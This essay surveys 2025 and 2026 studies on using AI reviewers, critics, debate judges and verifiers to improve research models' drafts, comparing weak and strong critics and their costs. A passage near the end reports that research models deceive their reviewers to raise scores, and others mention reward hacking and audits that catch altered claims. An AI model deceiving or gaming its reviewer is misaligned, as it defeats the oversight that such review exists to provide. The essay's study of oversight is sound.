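
We can't tell from this experiment whether the rejections were sound. Each agent could call on a separate reviewer that saw only the finished paper and a conference review form. In about fifteen rounds, that reviewer never recommended acceptance. The researchers who wrote the two original papers then graded the agents' work and also rejected it, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reviewer that rejected everything would have the same record as one that could recognize bad research.

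The external review tools did not all agree. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this recommendation in their final reports. An agent that gives too much weight to the most lenient reviewer also defers too much, and it may stop improving a paper that needs more work.

The *Nature* comparison can't settle the question either, because all 82 papers were eventually published and the scientists rated criticisms rather than verdicts. A proper test would give the same reviewers both good and bad papers on the same research question. Kirgis and colleagues could have run a small version by submitting the original authors' papers to the reviewer that kept rejecting the agents' drafts.

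### Letting the author contest a criticism

The obvious way to keep a research model from simply obeying its reviewer is to let it dispute a criticism before acting on it. *DIAGPaper* (Zou, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a system that looks for weaknesses in papers. Reviewer agents each examine one aspect of the paper, such as its statistics or choice of baselines. An author agent then checks every criticism against the full text and replies with evidence. The reviewer and author agents can argue for up to three rounds, and the system drops a criticism if its combined score for validity and evidence falls below 0.4.

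About 40% of the criticisms survived rebuttal. For one paper on language models for antibodies, reviewers made 36 criticisms and 14 survived. One that failed was that the paper had not tried other training objectives. The author agent pointed to the paper's explanation and experiments, and argued that not testing every option is different from poor design. The criticism scored 0.32.

Zou and colleagues measured the effect on 100 papers for which senior reviewers had marked each point in the human reviews as valid or invalid. They compared the system's criticisms with the valid points using F1, which combines the share of criticisms that match a valid point with the share of valid points found. Removing the author agent lowered F1 from 50.2 to 45.2, the largest drop from removing any single part. Removing the step that ranks criticisms by severity lowered it to 48.5. That step might have helped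 Kirgis and colleagues' agents.

This is a modest gain on a measure of criticisms. Zou and colleagues did not revise any papers, so they can't say whether projects would turn out better. They also tested only papers about AI. An author agent that can win arguments may also win when it is wrong, as the research model does when it ignores sound feedback.

Rebuttal should work best when the answer is in the paper. It could have caught the complaint about the air-pollution study, because the author agent would have found the equation. It would help less with excessive demands. Three doctoral students checked DIAGPaper's criticisms that no human reviewer had made, and 71% of the failures were plausible points that asked too much of the paper, such as large extra experiments. An author agent that knew no more than the reviewer about the customs of particle physics would probably also have conceded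 the point about CERN.

This version would not have saved the idea in Agon either, because the reviewer there was wrong about another paper and DIAGPaper does not search the literature. To dispute claims about novelty, a research model needs access to the papers cited against it and an instruction to read more than the abstract.

Agon handles disputes differently at the writing stage. A deliberately hostile reviewer makes the strongest case for rejecting the paper, and a separate adjudicator decides which criticisms the paper already answers. The writer has to fix only the rest and doesn't have to judge its own defence. Sun and colleagues don't report a measured effect of this arrangement.

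Reviewers can also challenge each other's criticisms before the author sees them. In *Discuss More, Comment Less*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave six reviewing roles to copies of one model. A criticism is dropped if at least three of the other five reviewers oppose it, and its proposer can revise or withdraw it after the discussion. The remaining criticisms go to a weighted vote. Authors received about four comments per paper from this process, compared with 13 to 18 from two simpler reviewers.

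Three AI judges found that revising in response to these few comments improved most papers. Compared with papers revised using the longer reviews from a single copy of the same model, these papers were better with one writing system and mostly worse with the other. The reviews were also short without the discussion, at about four and a half comments per paper. Another weakness of a vote among copies of one model is that if one copy accepts a mistaken objection, the others probably will too, and no author is there to answer it.

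## Can a weaker reviewer guide a stronger research model?

A weak reviewer's verdicts on a strong model's work are unreliable, but its critiques may still be useful, because the research model can select which ones to act on. Whether this works depends on how much knowledge a useful critique requires.

The case against is that a reviewer has to notice that something is wrong, find it and suggest a change, which a weaker model may be unable to do. If it can't solve the problem, it has no sound answer to compare with the draft, and a strong model's errors are hard to spot just by reading. It may then approve nearly everything, like the reviewer in Tanveer's experiment that changed none of 100 answers, or it may guess and send the research model to fix an error that isn't there.

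Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, reply that this demands too much of a critic. A critic can point out incomplete reasoning, a missing condition or a boundary case that needs checking, and the stronger model can work out the rest from what it already knows. The critique only has to avoid being misleading. People give this kind of critique when they tell a chatbot that it has ignored part of their question, even if they couldn't have written the answer themselves.

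This reply's weakness is that such general advice contains little information about the draft. For example, "Check the boundary cases" applies to almost any program. If the advice helps, the benefit may come from the model taking a second look, and simply telling it to look again might work just as well.

### Small critics and larger models

Jin and colleagues tested the idea with two pairs of models. The strong model answered a question, the weak model critiqued the answer, and the strong model revised it. No step judged whether the first answer was right, so the strong model revised right and wrong answers alike. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with one final answer per problem and with 16, where a problem counts as solved if at least one of the 16 is right.

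| Benchmark | Strong model and critic | One answer: alone | One answer: with critic | 16 answers: alone | 16 answers: with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-1.7B | 71.67 | 75.00 | 86.67 | 90.00 |
| GPQA Diamond | Phi-4 (14B), Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 50.51 | 51.99 | 83.84 | 90.40 |
| IFEval | Phi-4 (14B), Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 61.61 | 72.11 | 77.82 | 90.76 |

Qwen3-1.7B solved only 40% of the AIME problems alone, so the capability gap was large. But the rise from 71.67% to 75.00% is a net gain of two problems out of 60. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the gain with one answer is about three questions. Differences this small could easily be luck. Only IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a minimum length, shows a large gain with one answer.

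The gains with 16 answers are harder to interpret. Without an answer key, nobody can tell which of the 16 is right. The score can also rise just because the answers vary more. On questions with four options, like those in GPQA, guessing at random 16 times would score 99%. A critique that makes the model switch between options can therefore raise the score without making the model better at science, which may be why GPQA rose by 6.6 points with 16 answers but only 1.5 with one.

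Reviewed answers also take more calls to the strong model, which writes each one twice. Sixteen calls produce 16 plain answers or eight reviewed ones. With the number of calls held equal, review still does much better on IFEval (88.1% against 77.8%) and slightly better on GPQA (86.4% against 83.8%), but slightly worse on AIME (85.0% against 86.7%).

### Do the critiques need to be good?

To test how much the quality of a critique matters, Jin and colleagues chose one critique for each problem and reused it for all of Phi-4's answers. The "best" critiques had preceded a change from a wrong answer to a right one, and the "worst" had preceded the reverse. With one answer per problem, Phi-4 scored 73.81% on IFEval with the best critiques and 68.29% with the worst. Even the score with the worst critiques was 6.68 percentage points above the original 61.61%.

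This is some evidence against the claim that a critique helps by pointing in the right direction, but the test is weak. Many prompts probably had no harmful critique to choose, so their "worst" critique may have been an ordinary one. With only one answer there should be only one critique to choose from, so it is unclear how the best and worst could differ. With 16 answers there was a real choice, and the result was similar, with the worst critiques giving 87.99%, still ten points above the score without any.

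On GPQA, bad critiques did lower the score. With four answers per question, Phi-4 scored 74.75% without critiques and 68.18% with the worst ones. Even randomly chosen critiques lowered the score to 72.22%, so part of the drop came from reusing one critique for all four answers, which probably made them more alike. The four-point gap between random and worst critiques is a better estimate of the harm from a misleading critique. A wrong hint about a science question can lead the model to a wrong option, while a poor critique of an essay may still prompt it to reread the instructions.

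Jin and colleagues then trained strong models with weak critiques. Phi-4's average score on IFEval rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. But they kept only critiques that led to a correct revision, so the training also relied on a source of correct answers.

### Would a second try have done as well?

Jin and colleagues did not include the comparison that matters most, in which the strong model revises its answer without a critique. Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, show why it matters. In their experiments, one model wrote a draft and a second model reviewed and rewrote it. In one control, the second model answered the question from scratch. In another, it received the review instructions with an empty placeholder instead of the draft, such as a program whose main function did nothing. With each term standing for an accuracy, the total gain splits into three parts:

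gain = (from scratch − draft) + (placeholder − from scratch) + (real draft − placeholder)

Ning and colleagues call these the effects of re-solving, scaffold and content. When GPT-5-mini rewrote a weaker model's answers to GPQA questions, accuracy rose by 17.7 points. Of these, 14.6 came from re-solving, in which the stronger model answers the question itself. In a second pair of models, re-solving accounted for more than the whole gain.

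On programming problems, the placeholder had the largest effect. Gemini 3 Flash solved 43.1% from scratch, 86.0% with the placeholder and 78.1% with a weaker model's draft, so the draft helped less than an empty template. Better algorithms are unlikely to explain the jump from 43% to 86%. Ning and colleagues think the placeholder prompted the model to finish the surrounding code and handle input and output properly. IFEval failures are also often about form, so rereading the request might explain much of Phi-4's 10.5-point gain there.

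*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) makes the missing comparison on other tasks. Each of its 13 open models, ranging from 1 to 120 billion parameters, served as both student and teacher. The problems covered olympiad mathematics, competitive programming, unfamiliar languages and visual grid puzzles. When an automatic checker found an answer wrong, the student received either a teacher's feedback or only an instruction to revise, then tried again, up to ten attempts in all.

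Averaged over the students, retrying without feedback produced 43% to 56% of the gain they achieved with their best teacher, depending on the task. Feedback from the student itself added little on most tasks. These students had an advantage over Jin and colleagues' models, because the checker accepted the first right answer and no later revision could spoil it. The figures therefore don't show how much Phi-4 would have gained alone, but they suggest that the missing baseline could be large.

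Some of the best teachers appeared to be weaker than their students. On the programming problems, gpt-oss-120b solved about 68% at the first attempt and 77.5% after ten attempts without feedback. It reached 82.4% with its own feedback and 86.5% with feedback from Gemma4-26B, which had solved only about a third of the problems at its first attempt. Both kinds of feedback drew on test results that gpt-oss-120b didn't have when it retried without feedback, so the four-point gain over its own feedback is a fairer measure of what Gemma added than the nine-point gain over retrying. On olympiad mathematics, where there were no tests to report, Gemma's feedback raised gpt-oss-120b's score only from 67.8% to 69.7%.

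Even these gains may not come from the weaker model's guidance. Cupiał and colleagues picked the best of 13 teachers after seeing the results, which favours teachers that scored well by chance. Gemma's first attempts also seem to understate its ability, because it eventually solved 86.7% of the programming problems using its own feedback.

### Who should rewrite the draft?

In Jin and colleagues' system, the stronger model always writes the final answer. Ning and colleagues tested what happens when the weaker model rewrites the stronger model's draft instead.

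| Benchmark | Stronger model, then weaker model | Stronger alone | Weaker alone | Weaker rewrites the stronger's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.3% | 62.6% | 72.2% |
| GPQA | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o-mini | 89.9% | 34.3% | 57.6% |
| HLE | GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 18.0% | 14.2% | 16.4% |
| HLE | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o-mini | 41.7% | 11.1% | 22.0% |
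| LiveCodeBench | GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 59.5% | 52.2% | 64.6% |
| LiveCodeBench | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-4o-mini | 43.7% | 28.2% | 51.6% |

On the science and expert questions, rewriting by a weaker model lowered accuracy in every pair. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote Gemini 3 Flash's answers, accuracy on GPQA fell by 32 points. If the weaker model only comments, the stronger model can keep a right answer, which may be the main reason to separate critiquing from rewriting.

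On the programming tasks, letting Gemini 3 Flash try again would have helped far more than giving its drafts to GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini raised the success rate of those drafts from 43.7% to 51.6%, far above what it could do alone, but Gemini 3 Flash reached 86.0% with only the empty placeholder to work from. Many of its drafts were probably close to working.

### Critics for code

A weak critic has a better chance on coding tasks, since spotting a bug can be easier than writing the solution. *Generate-Feedback-Refine* (Pan, Phang and colleagues, 2025) varied model strength separately for writing the program, giving feedback and revising. In some cases, weaker models' feedback was as effective as stronger models'. Feedback followed by revision consistently improved results on APPS, a collection of programming problems, and DS-1000, which covers data science. On MBPP, a set of short Python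 exercises, it mainly helped when a weaker model had written the program, perhaps because stronger models had left few errors to fix.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, first tested untrained critics of different sizes on competitive programming problems, letting them see the results of running the code. They conclude that critics less capable than the model writing the code typically make its results worse, but this happened in only one of the three such pairs they tested. A 7B critic lowered a 14B model's success rate by 9% and left a 32B model's unchanged, while a 14B critic raised the 32B model's by 30%. These are relative changes, consistent with the models initially solving only about ten problems each, so a 9% drop could be a single problem.

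They then trained Qwen2.5-Coder 32B as a critic, first on critiques written with knowledge of the test results, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded critiques leading to programs that passed the tests. During training, a copy of the same model without the critic training wrote the programs. The trained critic then reviewed GPT-4o's programs without seeing any test results. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over five runs.

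| | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder alone | 7.9 | 30.5 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o alone | 20.6 | 32.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o with its own critique | 21.0 | 34.8 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o with the untrained critic | 20.2 | 35.4 | 76.7 |
| GPT-4o with the trained critic | 23.0 | 33.4 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o with the trained critic, five rounds | 25.5 | 34.1 | 77.9 |

CodeContests is the only one of these benchmarks with a clear capability gap between the two models, and the trained critic helped most there, adding 2.4 points in one round and 4.8 in five. A second attempt in the same loop with the untrained critic's weak critiques gave no gain, repairing 3.5% of the programs and damaging 3.9%. Training the critic raised repairs to 5.0% and cut damage to 2.6%.

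This is better evidence for weak guidance than Jin and colleagues' small gains on AIME and GPQA, because the control rules out the second attempt as the explanation. It also shows that the critic learned to improve programs despite being weaker at writing them. But the training needed thousands of problems with tests, and on LiveCodeBench the untrained critic did better than the trained one.

Advice from trained advisors can also help newer models. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained small open models to write advice for larger ones. The advice improved GPT-5.2's performance on a set of tax problems by 27.4% and reduced the steps Gemini 3 Pro took on software tasks by 24.6%. An advisor trained with a cheaper model could also help a frontier model. Each advisor specializes in one kind of task, so it may have learned more about that task than the larger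 model has.

### Giving a weak reviewer arguments

Another approach is to give the weak reviewer arguments from stronger models. In a debate, two strong models defend opposing answers and a weaker judge picks one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., October 2026) compared human and AI judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over claims about little-known developments in science and technology, and each judge chose an answer before and after reading the debate.

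| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People without expertise | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The human gain, GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were all statistically significant. People did not improve when a single model argued for one answer (51.3% before and 48.8% after), so they seem to have needed to hear both sides.

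The paper's title overstates the contrast. Most of the AI judges were far more accurate than the people even after the debate, and they probably already knew many of the facts, which left them less room to improve. When Carro and colleagues instructed half of the AI judges to hold a false belief about the topic, accuracy started near 50%, and debate raised it significantly for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Worryingly, Gemma, the smallest judge in the table, was often right at first but ended up no better than chance.

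Increasing a panel of weak AI judges from three to seven brought no significant gain. In panels of identical models, discussion tended to pull judges towards the majority view, and judges that were right changed their answers more often than judges that were wrong. But discussion improved a seven-judge panel of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests why arguments help some AI judges and not others. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge gave the verdict. In three of five pairs of models, adding the critic clearly improved the verdicts, mainly because the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, it made no difference.

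The capability gap between critic and judge did not predict which pairs would benefit. Qwen3.5-122B and gpt-oss-120b each solved about nine percentage points more of the programming problems than the smaller model that judged them, but only the Qwen judge improved. In the pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other pairs, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge checked the solution less after receiving a critique. This explanation is plausible but not established, because it rests on only five pairs.

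A long exchange may not be necessary. Elasky and colleagues found that one critique gave most of the benefit and that rebuttals added nothing measurable. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that a further turn helped when the experimenters made the judge especially weak by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to short replies. But this judge still performed much worse than the normal judge did with the same debate.

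In a research system, a weak reviewer should receive objections it can test, such as an input that makes a program fail. It can't run a test on a persuasive argument about how to interpret the results, and may simply believe the argument. The system also needs a second model that judges drafts better than the reviewer does. If the system has one, it could send that model's critique straight to the research model.

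### When weak guidance works

For a weaker reviewer to help, the research model must be able to fix its own errors when prompted to check its work. Mei and colleagues found that two of their stronger coding agents each solved 6.2 percentage points more of the hard DeepSWE tasks when they reviewed themselves, a gain at least as large as from Claude's reviews. A self-reviewer has the same knowledge as the agent, so this result supports Jin and colleagues' idea that a critic can help a model use knowledge it already has, although the reviews also used extra computation. In Cupiał and colleagues' experiments, the choice of student explained about 80% to 96% of the variation in gains, depending on the task, while the choice of teacher explained at most 13%.

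A weak reviewer with better information might supply a fact or skill that the research model lacks, but vague encouragement won't. When Cupiał and colleagues gave teachers the correct answers to the language puzzles, without letting them reveal them to the students, the students' final accuracy rose from 19.5% to 46.3%. The effect was much smaller in mathematics. In research, the extra information could be a failed test, a dataset's documentation or the full text of a paper that the research model has only seen summarized.

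For a weaker reviewer to help, its bad advice must also do little harm. Cupiał and colleagues used a checker to prevent feedback from spoiling right answers, and Xie and colleagues' training made damaging critiques rarer. Mei and colleagues' critic was strong, but checking its notes still mattered, and a weak critic would probably need those checks more.

These conditions favour using weak reviewers for the parts of a paper with explicit requirements. A small model might catch that the abstract and the table give different numbers, or that the methods section omits a planned control, and a capable research model could then confirm and fix the problem. Judging whether the control was the right one is closer to answering a GPQA question, where Jin and colleagues' critic added almost nothing. A research model that adopts nearly every criticism, as Fujimura's did, would be a poor match for a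 weak reviewer on such questions.

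## How capable a reviewer is worth paying for?

Every reviewer costs money, and a very weak one is no help. In Tanveer's experiment, Llama-3.1-8B doubled the tokens used on each problem without changing a single answer. Tanveer calls the level below which a reviewer adds tokens but changes no answers the capability floor. Whether a model is above that floor can depend on the prompt.

A very capable reviewer may also cost more than it is worth. In Kim and colleagues' writing tasks, replacing an 8B critic with a 32B or 70B one added at most 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. Even a large reviewer can miss most of a strong research model's errors, as Qwen2.5-72B did with Qwen3-32B's.

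### Varying the size of each model

*Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* gives the most direct evidence on how large a critic needs to be. One model wrote a draft, a second critiqued it and a third revised it once. The experiments varied one model's size at a time and kept the other two at the largest size. The Qwen3 models ranged from 0.6B to 32B, and Google's Gemma 3 models from 1B to 27B.

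The five tasks were planning a day of meetings, summarizing news articles, solving logic puzzles, making programs faster, and writing a missing sentence in a short story. The table shows the difference between the best and worst scores as each model's size changed. The first four rows are in percentage points, and the last uses ratings by GPT-4.

| Task | Qwen3: research model | Qwen3: critic | Qwen3: refiner | Gemma 3: research model | Gemma 3: critic | Gemma 3: refiner |
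|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 16.0 | 9.0 | 32.0 | 24.0 | 8.0 | 34.0 |
| Summaries | 10.0 | 8.0 | 23.4 | 25.1 | 6.3 | 16.8 |
| Logic puzzles | 8.7 | 3.9 | 13.4 | 27.6 | 5.8 | 17.5 |
| Faster programs | 28.0 | 4.0 | 50.0 | 37.5 | 5.0 | 17.0 |
| Story sentence | 2.8 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 4.4 |

The critic's size mattered least in every comparison. With Qwen3, it changed the score by 0.6 to 9 points, while the refiner's size changed it by 5.6 to 50. With Gemma 3, the size of the model that wrote the draft mattered more than the refiner's on three of the five tasks. A developer who needs to save money should therefore use a smaller critic first. Whether to spend more on the drafting model or the refiner depends on the models and the task.

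The experiments also included the control that Jin and colleagues left out, revision without a critique. Revising with a 0.6B critic beat this control on every task, by an average of about 10 points for meetings and programs, 8 for logic puzzles, 5 for summaries and 4 for story sentences.

The critic's size still made some difference. For summaries, the smallest critic added about 5 points, but the gap between the best and worst critics was 8. For story sentences, having a critic added about 4 points, and its size made a difference of only 0.6. This comparison is rough because the gains from having a critic are averages over research models or refiners of all sizes, while the effects of critic size come only from pipelines with the largest ones.

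One reason for the small effect is that the critiques were of similar quality. In a sample from the logic puzzles, human graders found no misleading advice in 70% of the 32B critic's critiques and 64% of the 0.6B critic's. The larger critic's main advantage was that it found more errors. In one meeting plan, Ronald got 60 minutes instead of the 75 he needed, and Nancy's meeting started before she was free. The 0.6B critic found only the first problem, while the 32B critic found both. But a 32B refiner reworking the schedule to give Ronald more time may well find the problem with Nancy's meeting without being told.

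The refiner's size mattered much more. In 12 of the 30 combinations of task and refiner size, the revised output was worse than the unrevised draft. All 12 had a refiner of 8B or less working on a 32B model's draft. In 41 of 50 failures examined for the 0.6B refiner, the critique was not misleading, but the refiner spoiled correct parts of the draft while trying to follow it. In the other nine, the refiner followed misleading advice that a 32B refiner ignored. This doesn't show that large refiners usually resist bad advice, because the sample included only cases in which the 32B refiner had done better.

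Having a cheaper model revise the research model's draft could make it less accurate. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote Gemini 3 Flash's science answers, accuracy fell by 32 points. Most research systems avoid this problem because the research model revises its own draft.

The experiments probably understate the value of a capable critic for research. The meeting plans involved at most five people and the puzzles at most ten cells, which a small model has a fair chance of checking. No model could write more than 700 tokens at a time, which left little room for the long reasoning that improved reviews in *Hard2Verify*. The experiments also allowed only one round of revision. In the comparisons of critic size above, the critic was never larger than the research model, so those comparisons show what a developer loses by choosing a smaller critic but not what a more capable one would add.

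### When a small critic is a false economy

Nath, Kumar and Lall (2026), in *Prompt Codebooks*, found a much larger effect of critic size. Their system learns to write prompts for Llama-3.1-8B. It keeps a list of 16 short instructions and combines four of them into a prompt for each question. A critic, used only during training, compares Llama's answer with the correct one and explains which part of the system was at fault, and the system rewrites that part.

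With an 8B critic, the average score over six benchmarks rose from 35.54 to 49.44. With a 3B critic, it rose only to 39.92, less than a third of that gain, and most of the improvement came from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. On a test of instruction following, the prompts trained with the 3B critic scored 28.5, lower than the 31.0 scored without any training.

Size may not explain the whole loss. The 8B critic's own instructions also improved during training, and the score was 45.00 when Nath and colleagues kept them fixed.

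One likely reason critic size mattered so much more here is that critiques changed instructions that the system reused on later questions, while a critique in the self-refinement experiments affected a single draft. The system went through its training questions 50 times, so the effects of bad critiques could build up. The model acting on the critiques was also smaller, and an 8B model was probably less able than a 32B refiner to fill in what the critic had missed. Nobody has tested either explanation.

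If the first explanation is right, a research system should use its best reviewer early. A bad comment on the plan can affect every experiment that follows, while one on the wording of the abstract affects only one paragraph.

### Checking the plan with a stronger model

*Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy and cost of reviewing plans. Its benchmark suite, AgentCARD, has different models plan a task, check the plan and carry it out. In the main test of plan checking, the tasks required an agent to choose and use software tools, and MiniMax-M2.7 always carried out the plan. If the model checking the plan found a concrete defect, the planner revised the plan, up to two times.

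| Planner | Accuracy with unchecked plans | Verifier | Accuracy with checked plans | Cost per task with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 69.9% | GLM-5.1 | 74.5% | $0.043 |
| GLM-5.1 | 69.9% | GPT-5.4 | 83.8% | $0.039 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.4% | GPT-5.4 | 80.4% | $0.070 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.4% | GLM-5.1 | 75.3% | $0.050 |

GPT-5.4 was the better planner, but the best team used it as the verifier. That team solved more tasks than the one with GPT-5.4 in both roles and cost 44% less. Jiang and colleagues explain that checking a short plan is cheaper than writing one. Better plans may also have saved work later, since the team cost slightly less than the one in which GLM-5.1 checked its own plans. In AgentCARD's two-model teams, the model that carries out the plan typically costs about six times as much as the planner, so a small saving in execution can pay for a good verifier.

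Accuracy fell by five points when GLM-5.1 checked GPT-5.4's plans, so a reviewer above the capability floor can still make results worse. GLM-5.1's feedback seems to have led GPT-5.4, the better planner, to change good plans. A reviewer that accepts nearly everything would prompt few such changes.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that a verifier is worth its cost only if it could plan better than the planner. GLM-5.1 gained 4.6 points from checking its own plans, which doesn't quite fit this rule, although they call the gain marginal. They also report that adding Qwen3.5-27B as a verifier raised accuracy on questions about financial documents from 53.3% to 62.7% at a similar cost.

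The closest equivalent in research is a critic that reads the proposed questions before the study begins. Fujimura's critic did this for about two dollars in a twelve-hour run. At that price, choosing a weaker critic saves very little. A review of the finished paper, by contrast, comes after the money for the experiments has been spent.

### The price of one more correct answer

Tanveer counted the tokens that each reviewer added, including those used for the revision. Dividing this count by the gain in accuracy gives the number of added tokens per additional correct answer. For gpt-oss-20b, this is 2,844 / 0.12 = 23,700 tokens.

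| Reviewer | Tokens per problem | Added by review | Extra correct answers per 100 problems | Tokens per extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 668 | – | – | – |
| Self-review | 2,207 | 1,539 | 6 | about 25,600 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3,511 | 2,844 | 12 | about 23,700 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,353 | 685 | 0 | – |

The estimates of tokens needed per additional correct answer are very uncertain. Twelve repairs in 100 problems are consistent with a true rate of about 6% to 20%, which would put gpt-oss-20b's figure between 14,000 and 45,000 tokens. Self-review's true gain could be zero, in which case using more tokens would not produce any more correct answers. A token from one model may also cost several times as much as a token from another, so a ranking by tokens can differ from a ranking by dollars.

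Without review, a correct answer took about 1,300 tokens (668 / 0.52), and each extra one from gpt-oss-20b's reviews took about 18 times as many. Someone who wants as many correct answers as possible, and doesn't care to which problems, would do better to use the tokens on new problems. Review makes more sense when someone needs the answer to a particular problem, as in most research.

Tanveer did not test spending the same number of tokens on more drafts instead of a review. The 3,511 tokens used per problem with gpt-oss-20b are enough for about five independent drafts, from which the system could take the most common answer. How well this works depends on how often the wrong answers match. Suppose the research model solves a problem 40% of the time. If it always makes the same mistake when it fails, the right answer wins a majority of five votes only 32% of the time. If its wrong answers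 are all different, two correct drafts are enough to win, and at least two are correct 66% of the time. Five drafts could therefore be much better or worse than one draft and a review.

Voting is rarely possible in research, because papers don't usually end in a single answer that a program can compare. The system therefore needs a reviewer anyway, to choose between drafts. New drafts are also expensive relative to reviews. In Fujimura's runs, each draft took at least five times as long as its review. At that ratio, a much more expensive reviewer could still cost less than one more draft. But responding to the review also costs money, and a reviewer that asks for unnecessary experiments can add far more to the total than the cost of its own tokens.

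### Fewer reviews and better records

Reviewing less often is another way to save money. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system in which a lead agent sends requests to other agents that write code or search the web. After a set number of requests, a reviewer reads the report so far and comments on its novelty, rigour and direction. The reviewer is switched off during exploratory rounds, when the system is only getting to know the data, which may also protect tentative ideas from early criticism.

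Queen and colleagues ran both the lead agent and the reviewer on Claude Opus 4.6 in all five of their studies. In some studies, they saved money by using a cheaper model to write and run the code, not by using a cheaper reviewer. They did not test how often the reviewer should step in, and they say they left out thorough tests of the system's parts because of the cost.

*ARIS* (Yang, Li and Li, 2026) describes a research system that lets users scale the amount of work from about 0.4 times the normal level to between five and eight times. The setting changes how many papers the system surveys, how many ideas it generates and how many rounds of review it runs. But the default reviewer, GPT-5.4, always reasons at its "xhigh" effort setting. A smaller run therefore gets fewer reviews, but each is done at the same effort as in a larger run.

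This seems sensible, given how much gpt-oss-120B's reviews improved with more reasoning in *Hard2Verify*. Another reason for caution, from Yang and colleagues, is that research models use various methods to deceive the reviewer and get a higher score. A weaker reviewer would presumably be easier to fool.

The evidence for ARIS is thin. In one overnight run, a paper's score rose from 5.0 to 7.5 out of ten over four rounds, and the system removed claims that its evidence did not support. The score came from the system's own reviewer, so an outside expert might not have seen the same improvement. Yang and colleagues also warn that too many rounds can make a paper worse.

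Better records can partly make up for a less capable reviewer. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from a DiscoveryAgent report, altered 25 to make the research look better, and had three versions of GPT-5.6 look for the altered claims. DiscoveryAgent stores every request, result and version of the code in a fixed structure. With access to these records, the most capable version scored an F1 of 0.965, and the two smaller versions scored nearly as high.

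In the same test on reports from two other systems, whose records were less orderly, scores were lower and dropped more when a smaller model did the checking. One altered report gave a dataset's coverage as 58.7% instead of 44.3%, and only three of six auditors noticed, because the relevant summary pointed to another file for the true figure instead of stating it. Without any records, the most capable model's F1 was no higher than 0.315 for any of the three systems.

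The altered claims came from different reports, so some were harder to find than others, but DiscoveryAgent's advantage remained after Queen and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. The test covers only whether a report matches its records, so a reviewer still needs expertise to judge whether the recorded analysis was the right one.

### Asking the same reviewer again

A developer could also run a cheap reviewer several times and accept a draft only if it passes every check. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, shows mathematically why this helps less than one might expect. Let *p* be the share of drafts that are correct, and *m*ₖ the share of wrong drafts that pass *k* checks. If the reviewer never rejects a correct draft, then:

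share of accepted drafts that are correct = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)·*m*ₖ)

In Han's example, half of the drafts are correct and a single check accepts 30% of the wrong ones. If five such checks were independent, only 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of the wrong drafts would pass all five, and 99.8% of the accepted drafts would be correct.

But some errors are harder for the reviewer to see than others, and each check mostly removes the easy ones. Han assumes a correlation of 0.3 between two verdicts on the same wrong draft. The second check then accepts 51% of the wrong drafts that passed the first, and the fifth accepts 74% of those that passed the first four. After five checks, 4.7% of the accepted drafts are still wrong, about 20 times as many as there would be if the checks were independent.

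More checks won't remove errors that the reviewer can't detect. If it can't detect 10% of the errors, at most 91% of accepted drafts in this example can be correct.

More checks can even lower the share of accepted drafts that are correct if the reviewer also rejects correct drafts. In another of Han's examples, a single check accepts 67% of the correct drafts and 30% of the wrong ones. The share of accepted drafts that are correct peaks at 78.7% after five checks and falls to 62.3% after twenty. By then, most correct drafts have failed at least one check, and a growing share of the remaining drafts contain errors that the reviewer almost always accepts.

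Han tested this theory only on synthetic data, and it applies to repeated checks of an unchanged draft. The theory does fit the results in *Hard2Verify*, where voting over repeated quick reviews barely helped. It suggests spending money on a different kind of check, such as running the code or using a model from another family. But a model from another family may not be different enough. Han cites a study by Kohli in which nine judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

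### Testing an existing pair

The evidence so far comes from particular models and tasks, so developers should test their own research model and reviewer together. The test needs drafts that the research model wrote, on problems that have known answers or that experts can mark. Planting errors in good drafts is easier, but a reviewer may catch planted errors and still miss the ones this research model tends to make. Every reviewer should judge the same drafts, as in Tanveer's experiment, so that none gets an easier set by chance.

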